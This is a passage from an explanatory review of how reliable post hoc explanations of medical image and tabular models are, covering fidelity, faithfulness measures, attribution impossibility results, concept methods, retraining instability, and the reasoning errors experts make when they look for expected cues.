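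| Concept bottleneck model | Estimated concepts and how they combine | Shown if the last part is simple | Depends on the last part | Errors in concept estimates may differ between groups | Can act through the concept estimates |

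## Does the explanation describe the model correctly?

A summary can leave out interactions and subgroups and still be accurate in what it reports. The first of the five claims is that the explanation is accurate, meaning that the network computes its grades in the way the explanation represents. Radiologists usually get a surrogate's fidelity as evidence for this claim, but fidelity can be perfect even when the claim is false.

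### A perfect imitation that reads the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features. The value of $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. An expert wants models to use $x_1$ and to ignore $x_2$. The model $B$ and its explanation $E$ are

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{I}[x_2 \geq 0], \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{I}[x_1 \geq 0]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The model reads only the prohibited feature, and the explanation mentions only the desired one. Because $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, the two conditions always hold or fail together. The expected disagreement is therefore

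$$L(E, B) = P\big(\mathbb{I}[x_1 \geq 0] \neq \mathbb{I}[x_2 \geq 0]\big) = 0$$

and the explanation has perfect fidelity.

In the knee example, if narrowed joints and hospital tags always occur together, a rule based on joint space gives the same predictions as a network that uses only the tag, and more test images from the same hospitals won't reveal the difference. Generating extra cases, as Ming and colleagues do for their rule lists, won't reveal it either if those cases preserve the correlation. The rule and the network give different predictions only on images that break the correlation, such as a healthy knee with a tag, so someone has to collect or construct such images to tell the two apart.

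Perfect correlation is rare, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. They assume that an expert will trust a model if its explanation includes the desired features, omits the prohibited ones, and disagrees with the model on no more than some tolerable share of cases, $\epsilon_+$. For a model that uses prohibited features, an explanation that wins this expert's trust exists whenever

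$$L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \leq \epsilon_+$$

Here $L(E, B)$ is the error of the best readable explanation, whatever features it uses. The second term, $\epsilon_R$, is the error of the substitute model that most closely matches the original without using the prohibited features. It counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the substitute and back. The last term, $\epsilon_A$, is the extra error from explaining the substitute in readable rules that the expert finds satisfactory. If each of the three is 1 per cent, the total is 4 per cent, so the explanation can mislead an expert who tolerates 5 per cent disagreement.

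In practice, much depends on $\epsilon_R$, which is small when the permitted features predict the prohibited one well, as a postcode may predict race. The theorem shows only that a misleading explanation exists, and an ordinary algorithm might not find it. Lakkaraju and Bastani searched for one deliberately. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail, and produced several rule sets to explain it. One rule set included race and gender and had 98.9 per cent fidelity. Another omitted both, listed two criminal-history features that the model did not use, and had 98.2 per cent fidelity. Law students who saw the second set mostly trusted the model, and the difference of 0.7 percentage points in fidelity would not have revealed the problem to them.

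### Tests that overstate faithfulness

Concept methods for images work on the network's own activations, but it is unclear whether this makes them less exposed to this problem. Kumar and Ahuja examined the evidence for methods that discover concepts without a predefined list, and found that each new method came with its own measure of faithfulness and that nobody had compared the measures with one another.

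Many of these measures rely on deletion. The analyst removes the concept ranked highest in the explanation, then the next, and records how far the network's performance falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the explanation identified what the network uses. But it is unclear what counts as removing a concept. A grey patch over the joint space may also cover a bone spur, and setting one concept's strength to zero may disturb others. The altered image or activation may also be unlike the training data, and networks behave unpredictably on such inputs. A fall in accuracy might then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the concept. Kumar and Ahuja point to earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features, so someone could also manipulate deletion tests deliberately.

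Other measures use a surrogate to turn the concepts back into an output, then compare that output with the network's. The scores are harder to interpret when the surrogate does much of the calculation itself. One measure rebuilds the network's activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's own final layer. Another trains an additional neural network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activations. A good score then shows that the output can be recovered from the concepts by a complex calculation that the expert can't do in her head. Neither measure uses the importance scores, although the expert often reads these first.

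Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), uses only what the explanation contains. It multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance for a class and adds up the results to obtain the class score. It then compares all the classes, not just the predicted one. If $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability from the explanation, the error for one image is

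$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

which is 0 when the probabilities match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A companion score measures the average error before the outputs become probabilities.

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they had deliberately spoiled. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's final layer, then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced its concepts with random directions as well. A sound measure should show no error for the perfect explanation and more error at each step. The table gives the average probability error for a network that recognises 101 kinds of object.

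| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the activations | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Trains an extra network | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The rebuilding measure did not detect the random importances at all. The measure with the extra network gave its best score to an explanation that was entirely random. Only SURF's score moved in the right direction at each step.

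In the same experiment, SURF's surrogate chose the network's top class for 97.5 per cent of images even with random importances, although the class probabilities were badly wrong. Fidelity measures agreement on the top class, so an explanation with meaningless importance scores would have met a 95 per cent fidelity requirement.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven existing methods, with five concepts for each class.

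| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Agreement on top class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns a large stock of directions | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | Groups object segments into subspaces | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | Finds subspaces instead of single directions | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE (unrelated to ICE curves) | Factorises activations | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | Factorises activations repeatedly | 0.878 | 90.6 |
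| ConceptSHAP | Learns directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | Uses singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2 |

Even the best explanation put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The ranking of methods also depended on the task. When a different network classified facial attributes, MCD reproduced 96.6 per cent of its answers and the sparse autoencoder 81.9 per cent. When a third network estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Adding concepts helped some methods but not others.

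These results justify doubt about the methods as people now use them, but the test has limits. SURF applies only to a network's final layer, where the true calculation is a weighted sum. This suits SURF's formula, so it gives the perfect explanation a perfect score. Some methods failed partly because they look for each class's concepts only in images of that class, so they are poorly suited to reproducing the scores for other classes.

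A good SURF score would not show that an explanation describes the model correctly either. If two directions in the final layer always rise and fall together, an explanation that uses one will reproduce the outputs of a network that uses the other, just as in the proof with $x_1$ and $x_2$. The score also doesn't depend on what the analyst names a direction, so it would be the same for "bone spur" as for "hospital tag".

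### What a feature score can establish about one patient

Shapley values come with mathematical guarantees, which have helped to make SHAP popular. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that two of these guarantees don't deliver what users expect of them. A method is complete if its scores for one case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data:

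$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients both have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the case being explained.

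A model with a single input shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be joint-space width, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with a baseline spread evenly over that range. The patient's value is 0.1. One model outputs $x$ everywhere, so its output for the patient is 0.1, its average is 0, and completeness fixes the score at 0.1. A second model outputs $0.2 - x$ near the patient's value, which also gives 0.1, and follows a different curve elsewhere so that its average is 0. Its score is also 0.1. But for this patient, a slightly wider joint space raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A reader can't tell the two models apart from the score, because it depends on how each model behaves for patients quite unlike this one.

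The main theorem generalises the example. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near a given case, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying flat. Take any rule that a user might apply to the feature's score to decide between them. Let specificity be the rule's guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity its guaranteed chance of recognising the second. Then

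$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. No rule that uses only the score comes with a better guarantee.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only methods that are complete and linear. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change, or LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. It also assumes a family of models flexible enough to bend as the second model does, which includes most neural networks and excludes linear models.

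The theorem is only about how the output would respond if a feature changed near one particular case. It doesn't directly cover global summaries, such as a mean absolute Shapley value over a thousand patients. That value contains more information than one patient's score, and the theorem leaves open how much an expert can learn from it. But the theorem does apply when an expert sees a long bar for joint space and concludes that narrowing would raise her patient's grade. A score of zero also doesn't show that the feature has no effect on that patient's grade.

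The theorem is also about the worst case over all models in the family, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed each feature to see how the networks responded, and compared this with what a user would infer from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result matters less to a radiologist, because the features were single pixels and she is interested in whole structures.

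Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one needs to know and then querying the model. To find out whether a feature affects the output near a case, the analyst changes the feature many times and looks for a change. If the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, then $n$ random tries within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability of at least

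$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five tries detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The cost rises steeply when the cue consists of several features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 tries for over 90 per cent. That is affordable for a computer, provided somebody has suggested looking at those ten pixels.

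Developers who continue to use feature scores can at least report the assumptions that define them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the scores have meaning only relative to these assumptions, which include the baseline, the path from the baseline to the case, and how the method perturbs inputs. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. A radiologist who learns that joint space scored 0.3 should therefore ask what baseline the score refers to.

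### Different example images, different explanations

Concept methods also require choosing the images that define the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues changed only these images while explaining the same network, which classified photographs by scene. They used two common collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The network had not been trained on either.

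The most important concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. When the researchers used both collections to label 123 individual units of the network, 60 units received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The choice of image collection affected TCAV as well. For 32 concepts that were common enough in both collections, the researchers computed a concept direction from each collection and compared the two. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), even though each direction was reasonably good at separating images with the concept from images without it. Moving towards "more of the concept" could therefore change the network's activations in two almost unrelated ways, depending on which collection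 defined the concept.

One probable cause is how often things occur together. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, and the explanation based on Pascal listed "dog" as important for recognising a cornfield. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using images that resemble the training data. But if radiographs with bone spurs usually carry a tag in the hospitals that supplied the knee network's training data, example images from those hospitals will produce a "bone spur" direction that partly represents the tag.

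Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks could be using some of the concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises the fittings and infers the room. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts and compared their precision with the network's precision for scenes, adjusting for how common each concept or scene is. The median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. The network scored 43.3 per cent for bathrooms, and the five concepts that one method ranked highest for them were all harder to recognise, with scores from 39.9 per cent for toilets down to 9.6 per cent for screen doors.

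If a network can't reliably detect a shower, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by their showers. More likely, both are correlated with something else in the picture. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers tested learnability with classifiers built on a different network's features. However, they also tried features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference.

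### When developers retrain the model

Developers routinely retrain models, for instance when new data arrive, and an explanation of one version may not hold for the next. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a short proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once reflect the model, stay the same when developers retrain it, and put every feature in order.

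Suppose a lender's model can use income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run, with a different random start, may produce an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking of the features by importance that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or report a tie. So no ranking can describe each model correctly, stay the same across training runs, and put every feature in order.

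How unevenly importance is split between two correlated features depends on the type of model. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, Caraker and colleagues derive that the feature chosen first receives $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is about 5, even though the two features may be equally informative. In their experiments, the formula needed a correction that makes the ratio smaller. For random forests, in which the trees don't build on one another, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

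The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their Shapley values, which gives steady results and shows ties. However, the average describes all the models together, and a hospital that installs one of them still needs to know what that model does.

This preprint by three independent researchers misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both. However, the preprint's central argument is short enough to check by hand, and the researchers also verified it with a proof assistant. Their estimate that 68 per cent of 77 public datasets show unstable rankings comes from their own survey and needs independent confirmation.

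Concept explanations can change with retraining too. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) applied TCAV to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second stretches of electrocardiogram. The data were 84 recordings, each about a day long, and the network was very accurate on patients it had not seen (an area under the curve of 0.976, where 1 is perfect). The researchers tested three concepts at each of three depths in the network, which gave nine results. The concepts were irregular spacing between beats, the proportion of abnormal beats, and closeness in time to a change of rhythm.

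Irregularly spaced heartbeats are a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a direction meant to represent irregularity might simply represent the diagnosis. Each direction was therefore recomputed using only stretches without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their sign and significance, one reversed sign, one lost its significance and one gained it.

Next they trained four more copies of the network on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training examples. They counted a result as replicated if it was statistically significant and had the same direction in all five networks, and as reversed if it was significant in the original network but significant in the opposite direction in at least one copy. They report three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results.

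One of the three replications does not meet the paper's own rule because it was not significant in the original network, so only two of the nine results replicated. Both came from the earliest depth, where more irregular spacing and more abnormal beats raised the score for atrial fibrillation in every network. At the middle depth, irregular spacing significantly raised the score in two networks, significantly lowered it in two others, and had no significant effect in the fifth.

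The rule makes reversals easier to find than replications, since one dissenting network is enough. But all four reversals remain if the rule requires two dissenting networks. The study is small, with one type of network and one database, so its proportions are weak evidence about other systems. It also can't show why the directions changed. The five networks may use the concepts differently, in which case each explanation could be faithful to its own network. Or TCAV may be an unreliable measure of how they use them. Either way, a cardiologist who approved one version based on such a result would have no grounds for approving the next without a new test.

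### Models that people can read directly

All these problems arise because the explanation is separate from the model. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which Lakkaraju and Bastani cite, urges developers to use interpretable models instead. An additive model, for instance, needs no separate approximation that could misrepresent it.

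Kumar and Ahuja accept that merging the model with its explanation removes the need to check faithfulness, but they raise the usual objection that such models often perform worse because the restriction limits what they can learn. The loss in performance varies with the task. In the knee-grading study by Koh and colleagues, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. When a readable model performs as well as the alternative, there is a strong case for following Rudin's advice.

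The case is clearest when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. With images, the expert also has to trust a concept bottleneck model's estimates of the concepts. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested these estimates for the post hoc concept bottleneck, a variant that doesn't require every training image to be labelled with its concepts. Its developers start from a trained network and find a direction for each concept from roughly a hundred example images. They then train a simple layer that computes the class from the strengths of the concepts.

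The test used photographs of 200 bird species, which people had labelled with 112 concepts such as "white throat". For each photograph, the researchers ranked the concepts by how much they contributed to the model's answer and checked whether the top one was present. It was present in 49.3 per cent of all photographs, and in 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. For one photograph of an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", though the bird's throat was black.

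Some of these failures may be harmless. A concept's contribution is its strength multiplied by its weight, so it is positive when both are negative. The absence of a white throat might thus count as evidence for a redstart, which would be sensible, but the test treats every absent concept as a failure. An expert who saw only "white throat" at the top of a list would still be misled, so such lists should show whether the presence or the absence of each concept counts as evidence.

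The results for location are harder to excuse. The researchers mapped where in the photograph each concept's signal came from and checked whether the strongest region contained the centre of the relevant body part. When the region covered one twelfth of the image, it contained the centre for 13.3 per cent of top-ranked concepts, compared with about 8 per cent for a region placed at random. When it covered half the image, the figure was 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The signal for "grey leg" in one photograph covered the whole bird, and the signal for "blue crown" in another came from around the leg.

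Aysel and colleagues attribute this partly to concepts that naturally occur together. If birds with grey legs usually share other features, a direction learned from examples of grey legs will respond to those features too. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of bottleneck. They expect models trained with concept labels for every image, like the one for knees, to do better. They also describe their measures as sanity checks, which don't establish how useful an explanation is.

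Even so, the findings limit what Rudin's advice can achieve for images. A radiologist who can read how a bottleneck model combines its concepts still needs evidence that the estimate of joint-space narrowing comes from the joint. One test is to replace the tag in tagged radiographs with matching background and see whether the estimate changes. If it does, the value labeled "joint-space narrowing" depends partly on the tag.

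## Why is finding the expected cues not proof of correct reasoning?

Suppose that the explanation is faithful. It ranks joint-space narrowing first, and the knee network's grades really do depend mainly on joint-space narrowing. A radiologist who now decides that the network reasons correctly is relying on an argument with two premises:

1. A sound model would rely on the expected cues.
2. This model relies on the expected cues.

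She concludes that the model is sound, meaning that it uses the right cues in the right way.

Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), writing about retinal photographs in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, say that if a model generally focuses on the informative parts of an image, this suggests that it works as desired. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe the same reasoning about a single case. A radiologist would probably trust a model's cancer diagnosis if she learned that it was based on the tissue she herself had identified as cancerous.

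Concluding that a model reasons correctly because it relies on the expected cues is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. A patient with measles will have a fever, but a patient with a fever may have one of many other illnesses. The argument would work if only sound models relied on the expected cues. But experts expect a model to use joint-space narrowing because it correlates with arthritis, and training favours any feature that correlates with the label. A flawed network trained on the same images will therefore usually rely on joint-space narrowing too, along with whatever makes it flawed.

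### What the evidence is worth

An invalid deduction can still provide evidence. A fever makes measles more likely, and how much more depends on how common fever is among people without measles. The same calculation works for models. The figures here are made up for illustration.

Suppose the radiologist is 80 per cent confident that a model is sound before she sees any explanation. Suppose also that 95 per cent of sound models produce a reassuring picture, with the expected cues at the top, and that 70 per cent of flawed models do so too. Of 1,000 such models, 800 are sound, and 760 of these produce the picture. The other 200 are flawed, and 140 of these produce it. The chance that a model with a reassuring picture is sound is therefore

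$$\frac{760}{760 + 140} \approx 0.84$$

The picture has raised her confidence from 80 to about 84 per cent. If only 20 per cent of flawed models produced the picture, 40 of them would pass instead of 140, and her confidence would rise further:

$$\frac{760}{760 + 40} = 0.95$$

A domain expert can see the expected cues whether or not the model reasons correctly, and might feel equally reassured in both cases. Checking for these cues is useful only to the extent that a flawed model would have produced a different result.

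*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), a paper on the philosophy of statistics, argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and, with high probability, would not have agreed so well if it were false. The reassuring picture agrees with the claim that the network is sound. But if 70 per cent of flawed models produce the same picture, the network would probably have passed even if it were flawed. Mayo's criterion concerns how well someone has tested a claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. The radiologist has barely tested the model. She is 84 per cent confident in it, but she was already 80 per cent confident before she looked at the picture.

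Mayo also warns against comparing a hypothesis with only one rival. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so by comparison it strongly supports the claim that 90 per cent are white. But it does little to rule out 30 or 60 per cent. A radiologist makes the same mistake if the only flawed network she imagines is one that ignores the joint. Suppose that 60 of the 200 flawed models ignore joint space and never produce the picture, while 140 use joint space together with a tag and always produce it. The picture rules out only the 60, and a second ranking of the same kind would reassure her again without ruling out any of the 140.

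The value of the check also depends on when the expert decides what to expect. If she reads the ranking first and then looks for a medical reason for each cue, she will often find one, even for a flawed model. Mayo notes more generally that someone free to construct a hypothesis after seeing the data can very probably find one that fits. Writing down the expected cues and their directions beforehand makes it harder for a flawed model to pass.

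Developers can also weaken the check by choosing which explanation to show. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that explanations may seem more understandable when they match what people expect, which creates a bias towards explanations that confirm prior beliefs. If each explanation of a flawed model has a 20 per cent chance of being reassuring, and a developer shows the most reassuring of five independent ones, the chance that experts see a reassuring explanation is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 per cent. This makes the strong check nearly as weak as the 70 per cent version.

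### Four ways to be wrong with the right cues

*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation as evidence from the model plus the meaning a person gives it. In each constructed case below, the evidence is correct but the expert misinterprets it.

A model can use another cue as well as the expected one. Suppose a network scores joint-space narrowing from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), adds 1 point if the image has a hospital tag, and diagnoses arthritis at 2 points or more. Joint space matters most, so a faithful ranking of the cues would put it first. But a knee with a narrowing score of 1 is diagnosed with arthritis only if the image has a tag. If a fifth of patients have that score, the tag determines their diagnosis.

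A model can use an expected cue in the wrong direction. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients on a ward will deteriorate. Doctors expect low blood oxygen to matter, and blood oxygen ranks first in feature importance. But in the training data, staff moved patients with low oxygen to intensive care so quickly that few deteriorated on the ward, so the model learned to treat low oxygen as a sign of low risk. A ranking that leaves out the direction of each feature's effect would not reveal this error. The predictions may even be accurate on that ward until staff start using them to decide whom to move.

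Cues can act in the right directions and still combine wrongly. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is proportional to both body weight $w$ and kidney function $r$, each scaled so that the average is 1, but a model adds them instead:

$$\text{correct dose} = 100\,w r \text{ mg}, \qquad \text{model's dose} = 100\,(w + r - 1) \text{ mg}$$

The model recommends higher doses for heavier patients and lower doses for those with weak kidneys, as a pharmacologist would expect. Its partial dependence curves for weight and kidney function are identical to those of the correct formula. The model and the formula also agree exactly whenever either value is average. But for a heavy patient with failing kidneys, say $w = 1.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the model recommends 70 mg when the correct dose is 30 mg.

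Finally, a pattern that holds on average can fail in a subgroup. Suppose 5 per cent of the X-rays used to explain a wrist-fracture network come from children. For adults, the network relies on the break in the bone, with an importance of 0.6, and ignores splints. For children, it relies on a splint, also with an importance of 0.6, and ignores the break. Averaged over all patients, the break scores 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the splint 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. This ranking would reassure an expert, although the network's output for every child depends on the splint.

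Engelmann and colleagues studied a network that detects three diseases in wide photographs of the retina. They averaged its heatmaps over the images of each disease, then averaged the three results into one map. The overall map matched medical knowledge, with the most weight around the optic disc, where the optic nerve is. But the map for retinal detachment also gave weight to a corner of the image that doesn't show the retina, and averaging made this harder to see in the overall map.

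The researchers then replaced everything except the lowest-ranked 5 per cent of the image with random noise. The remaining regions don't show the retina either, yet the network still performed better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.6 to 0.7 (chance is 0.5). The network may make little use of these regions when it has the whole image, because erasing the lowest-ranked half barely reduced performance. Engelmann and colleagues still advise investigating a possible artefact before deployment.

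### Rejecting a valid cue

An expert can also reject a sound model because it uses a cue she doesn't recognise. Haufe and colleagues warn that people who judge explanations err in both directions. A model may use complex statistical patterns that nobody yet knows about, and an expert may then reject a correct explanation of it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly objects to scoring explanations by their agreement with prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model, which may rely on something quite different, such as texture.

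In one possible example, Engelmann and colleagues' map for glaucoma unexpectedly gave some weight to the edges of the retina. They then found a study that reported changes on one side of the retina in glaucoma. They remain unsure whether the map reflects those changes, partly because the study used another kind of imaging.

Checking a model against known signs can even defeat the model's purpose. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75 per cent of cardiac arrests, and the developers wanted the system to learn new indicators from past calls. An expert who accepted only the indicators that dispatchers already know would reject the new ones the developers hoped to find.

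A model may also need a cue that is unrelated to the outcome by itself, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model has to adjust readings for age. Suppose, with simplified figures, that normal pressure is 115 at age 30 and 145 at age 75, and that two patients of these ages both have a reading of 150. The younger is 35 points above normal and the older only 5, so they need different predictions. The best model will give age substantial weight, even though age alone does not help predict the disease.

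*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how popular explanation methods behave in a problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. In the blood-pressure example, giving age some importance would describe the model correctly, because its predictions get worse without age. But an expert who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model, and one who doesn't know may conclude that the disease is related to age.

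Using a simpler model does not solve this problem, because an expert can misread a linear model's visible weight for age in the same ways. To interpret it, she also needs to know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in the data. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature so that the model's output doesn't depend on sex.

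Both kinds of error are harder to avoid when experts have no settled list of expected cues. Amann and colleagues note that, for some medical questions, professionals may not agree on any ground truth. Two clinicians could then look at the same faithful ranking and disagree about whether to accept the model. A developer who reports only the favourable opinion introduces the same bias as one who shows only the best of five explanations. If nobody understands the mechanism, experts have little to compare the ranking with. An unexplained cue then needs further research, and confidence in the model has to come from other evidence, such as tests on new patients.

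### What the model depends on and what causes the outcome

Even an expert who reads a ranking correctly learns only what affects the model's output. Bjøru and colleagues stress that a prediction differs from the attribute it predicts. The input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute. Editing a radiograph to widen the joint space may change the model's grade, but it doesn't change the knee.

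Sarpong and Commey found published papers that ignore this distinction. Some, for example, claim that one feature is more important than another in the phenomenon being studied, although the scores describe only the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong additional assumptions, and that interpreting the scores causally requires a separate, explicit causal model.

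Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the causal effect of a feature $X_i$ on an outcome $Y$ as the difference in the average outcome when someone sets the feature to a high value and when someone sets it to a low value:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$$

The notation $do$ means that the feature is set to a value by intervention, not merely observed to have it. Flaxman and colleagues generated data from five small causal structures, so they knew the true effects. They trained predictive models and compared each feature's SHAP importance with its causal effect. The table gives their results, with a simplified, invented medical example for each.

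| Role of the feature | Example | Important for prediction? | Does changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Smoking, for lung cancer | Yes | Yes |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome | Carrying a lighter, for lung cancer, when the data include smoking | No | No |
| Passes on another feature's effect | Blood pressure, for stroke, when salt raises blood pressure | Yes | Yes |
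| Acts only through another recorded feature | Salt, for stroke, when the data include blood pressure | No | Yes |
| Effect of the outcome | Fever, for an infection | Yes | No |
| Joint effect of the outcome and another feature | Hospital admission, for pneumonia, when broken legs also lead to admission | Yes | No |

The lighter is unimportant only because the data include smoking. Without the smoking data, carrying a lighter would help predict lung cancer, and a model would probably use it. Similarly, the hospital tag on knee radiographs helps the network make predictions because it has no separate record of the hospital.

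Whether a cue needs to be a cause depends on what people will use the model for. In diagnosis, an effect of the disease can be an excellent cue, so a doctor would be wrong to reject a model for infections because fever doesn't cause them. But choosing a treatment depends on causal effects, since bringing down the fever won't cure the infection. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may wrongly infer causes from explanations based on correlations.

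Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make a related distinction between versions of SHAP that fill in a missing feature from the whole data set and those that use only similar cases. They argue that the choice depends on the application, and found that one version performed better for modelling credit risk and the other for biological discovery. An expert judging a model needs a version that uses the whole data set, because it is true to the model.

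Flaxman and colleagues' method is designed to estimate causal effects directly from a table of observations. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects on simulated data from linear structures, but this fell to 0.74 for structures with hidden common causes, which are hard to exclude in medical data. The method describes the process that produced the data, so it can't show what a particular model depends on. It could still help an expert choose which features to investigate, such as those with high SHAP importance but no estimated causal effect.

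### What looking for the expected cues can achieve

Looking for the expected cues is most useful when they turn out to be missing. If a sound model would rely on them and this model doesn't, then this model is not sound. In the same way, the absence of fever would rule out measles if measles always caused fever.

In the illustrative figures with the weaker check, 40 of the 800 sound models and 60 of the 200 flawed ones do not produce the reassuring picture. A radiologist who sees a picture that isn't reassuring should lower her confidence that the model is sound from 80 to 40 per cent. That is a drop of 40 percentage points, whereas a reassuring picture raised her confidence by only 4.

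Refutation is also difficult. Mayo (2010) lists the usual problems for scientific hypotheses: a prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions, a failure may not show which assumption was wrong, and many hypotheses make an outcome only probable. With a model, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the expert's list of expected cues may be wrong. A surprising explanation is also weaker evidence of a flaw if sound models often use unfamiliar cues. If 30 per cent of sound models produced one, the same share as flawed models, the radiologist's confidence would stay at 80 per cent.

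The check is most useful against gross errors. Developers may have left patient identification numbers among the inputs, or trained a network that ignores the joint and uses only the tag. A faithful explanation can quickly reveal such an error if it includes the improper cue or the expert notices that the expected cues are missing. The illustrative check catches 30 per cent of flawed models, which is worthwhile if the explanation takes little compute and catching those models keeps them out of clinical trials.

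Experts can also make the check harder to pass. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its developers intend as a hypothesis and tries to refute it, using a test that a model will very probably fail if it violates the claim. An expert reading a global explanation can do something similar by asking for the direction of each effect, the joint effects of pairs of cues, and separate results for children or for each hospital. She should also write down beforehand which results would lead her to reject the model. These requests would expose the faults in the oxygen, dosing and splint examples. The tag is harder to catch because she has to suspect it before she can ask about it.

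## Can a global explanation expose a fault that nobody suspects?

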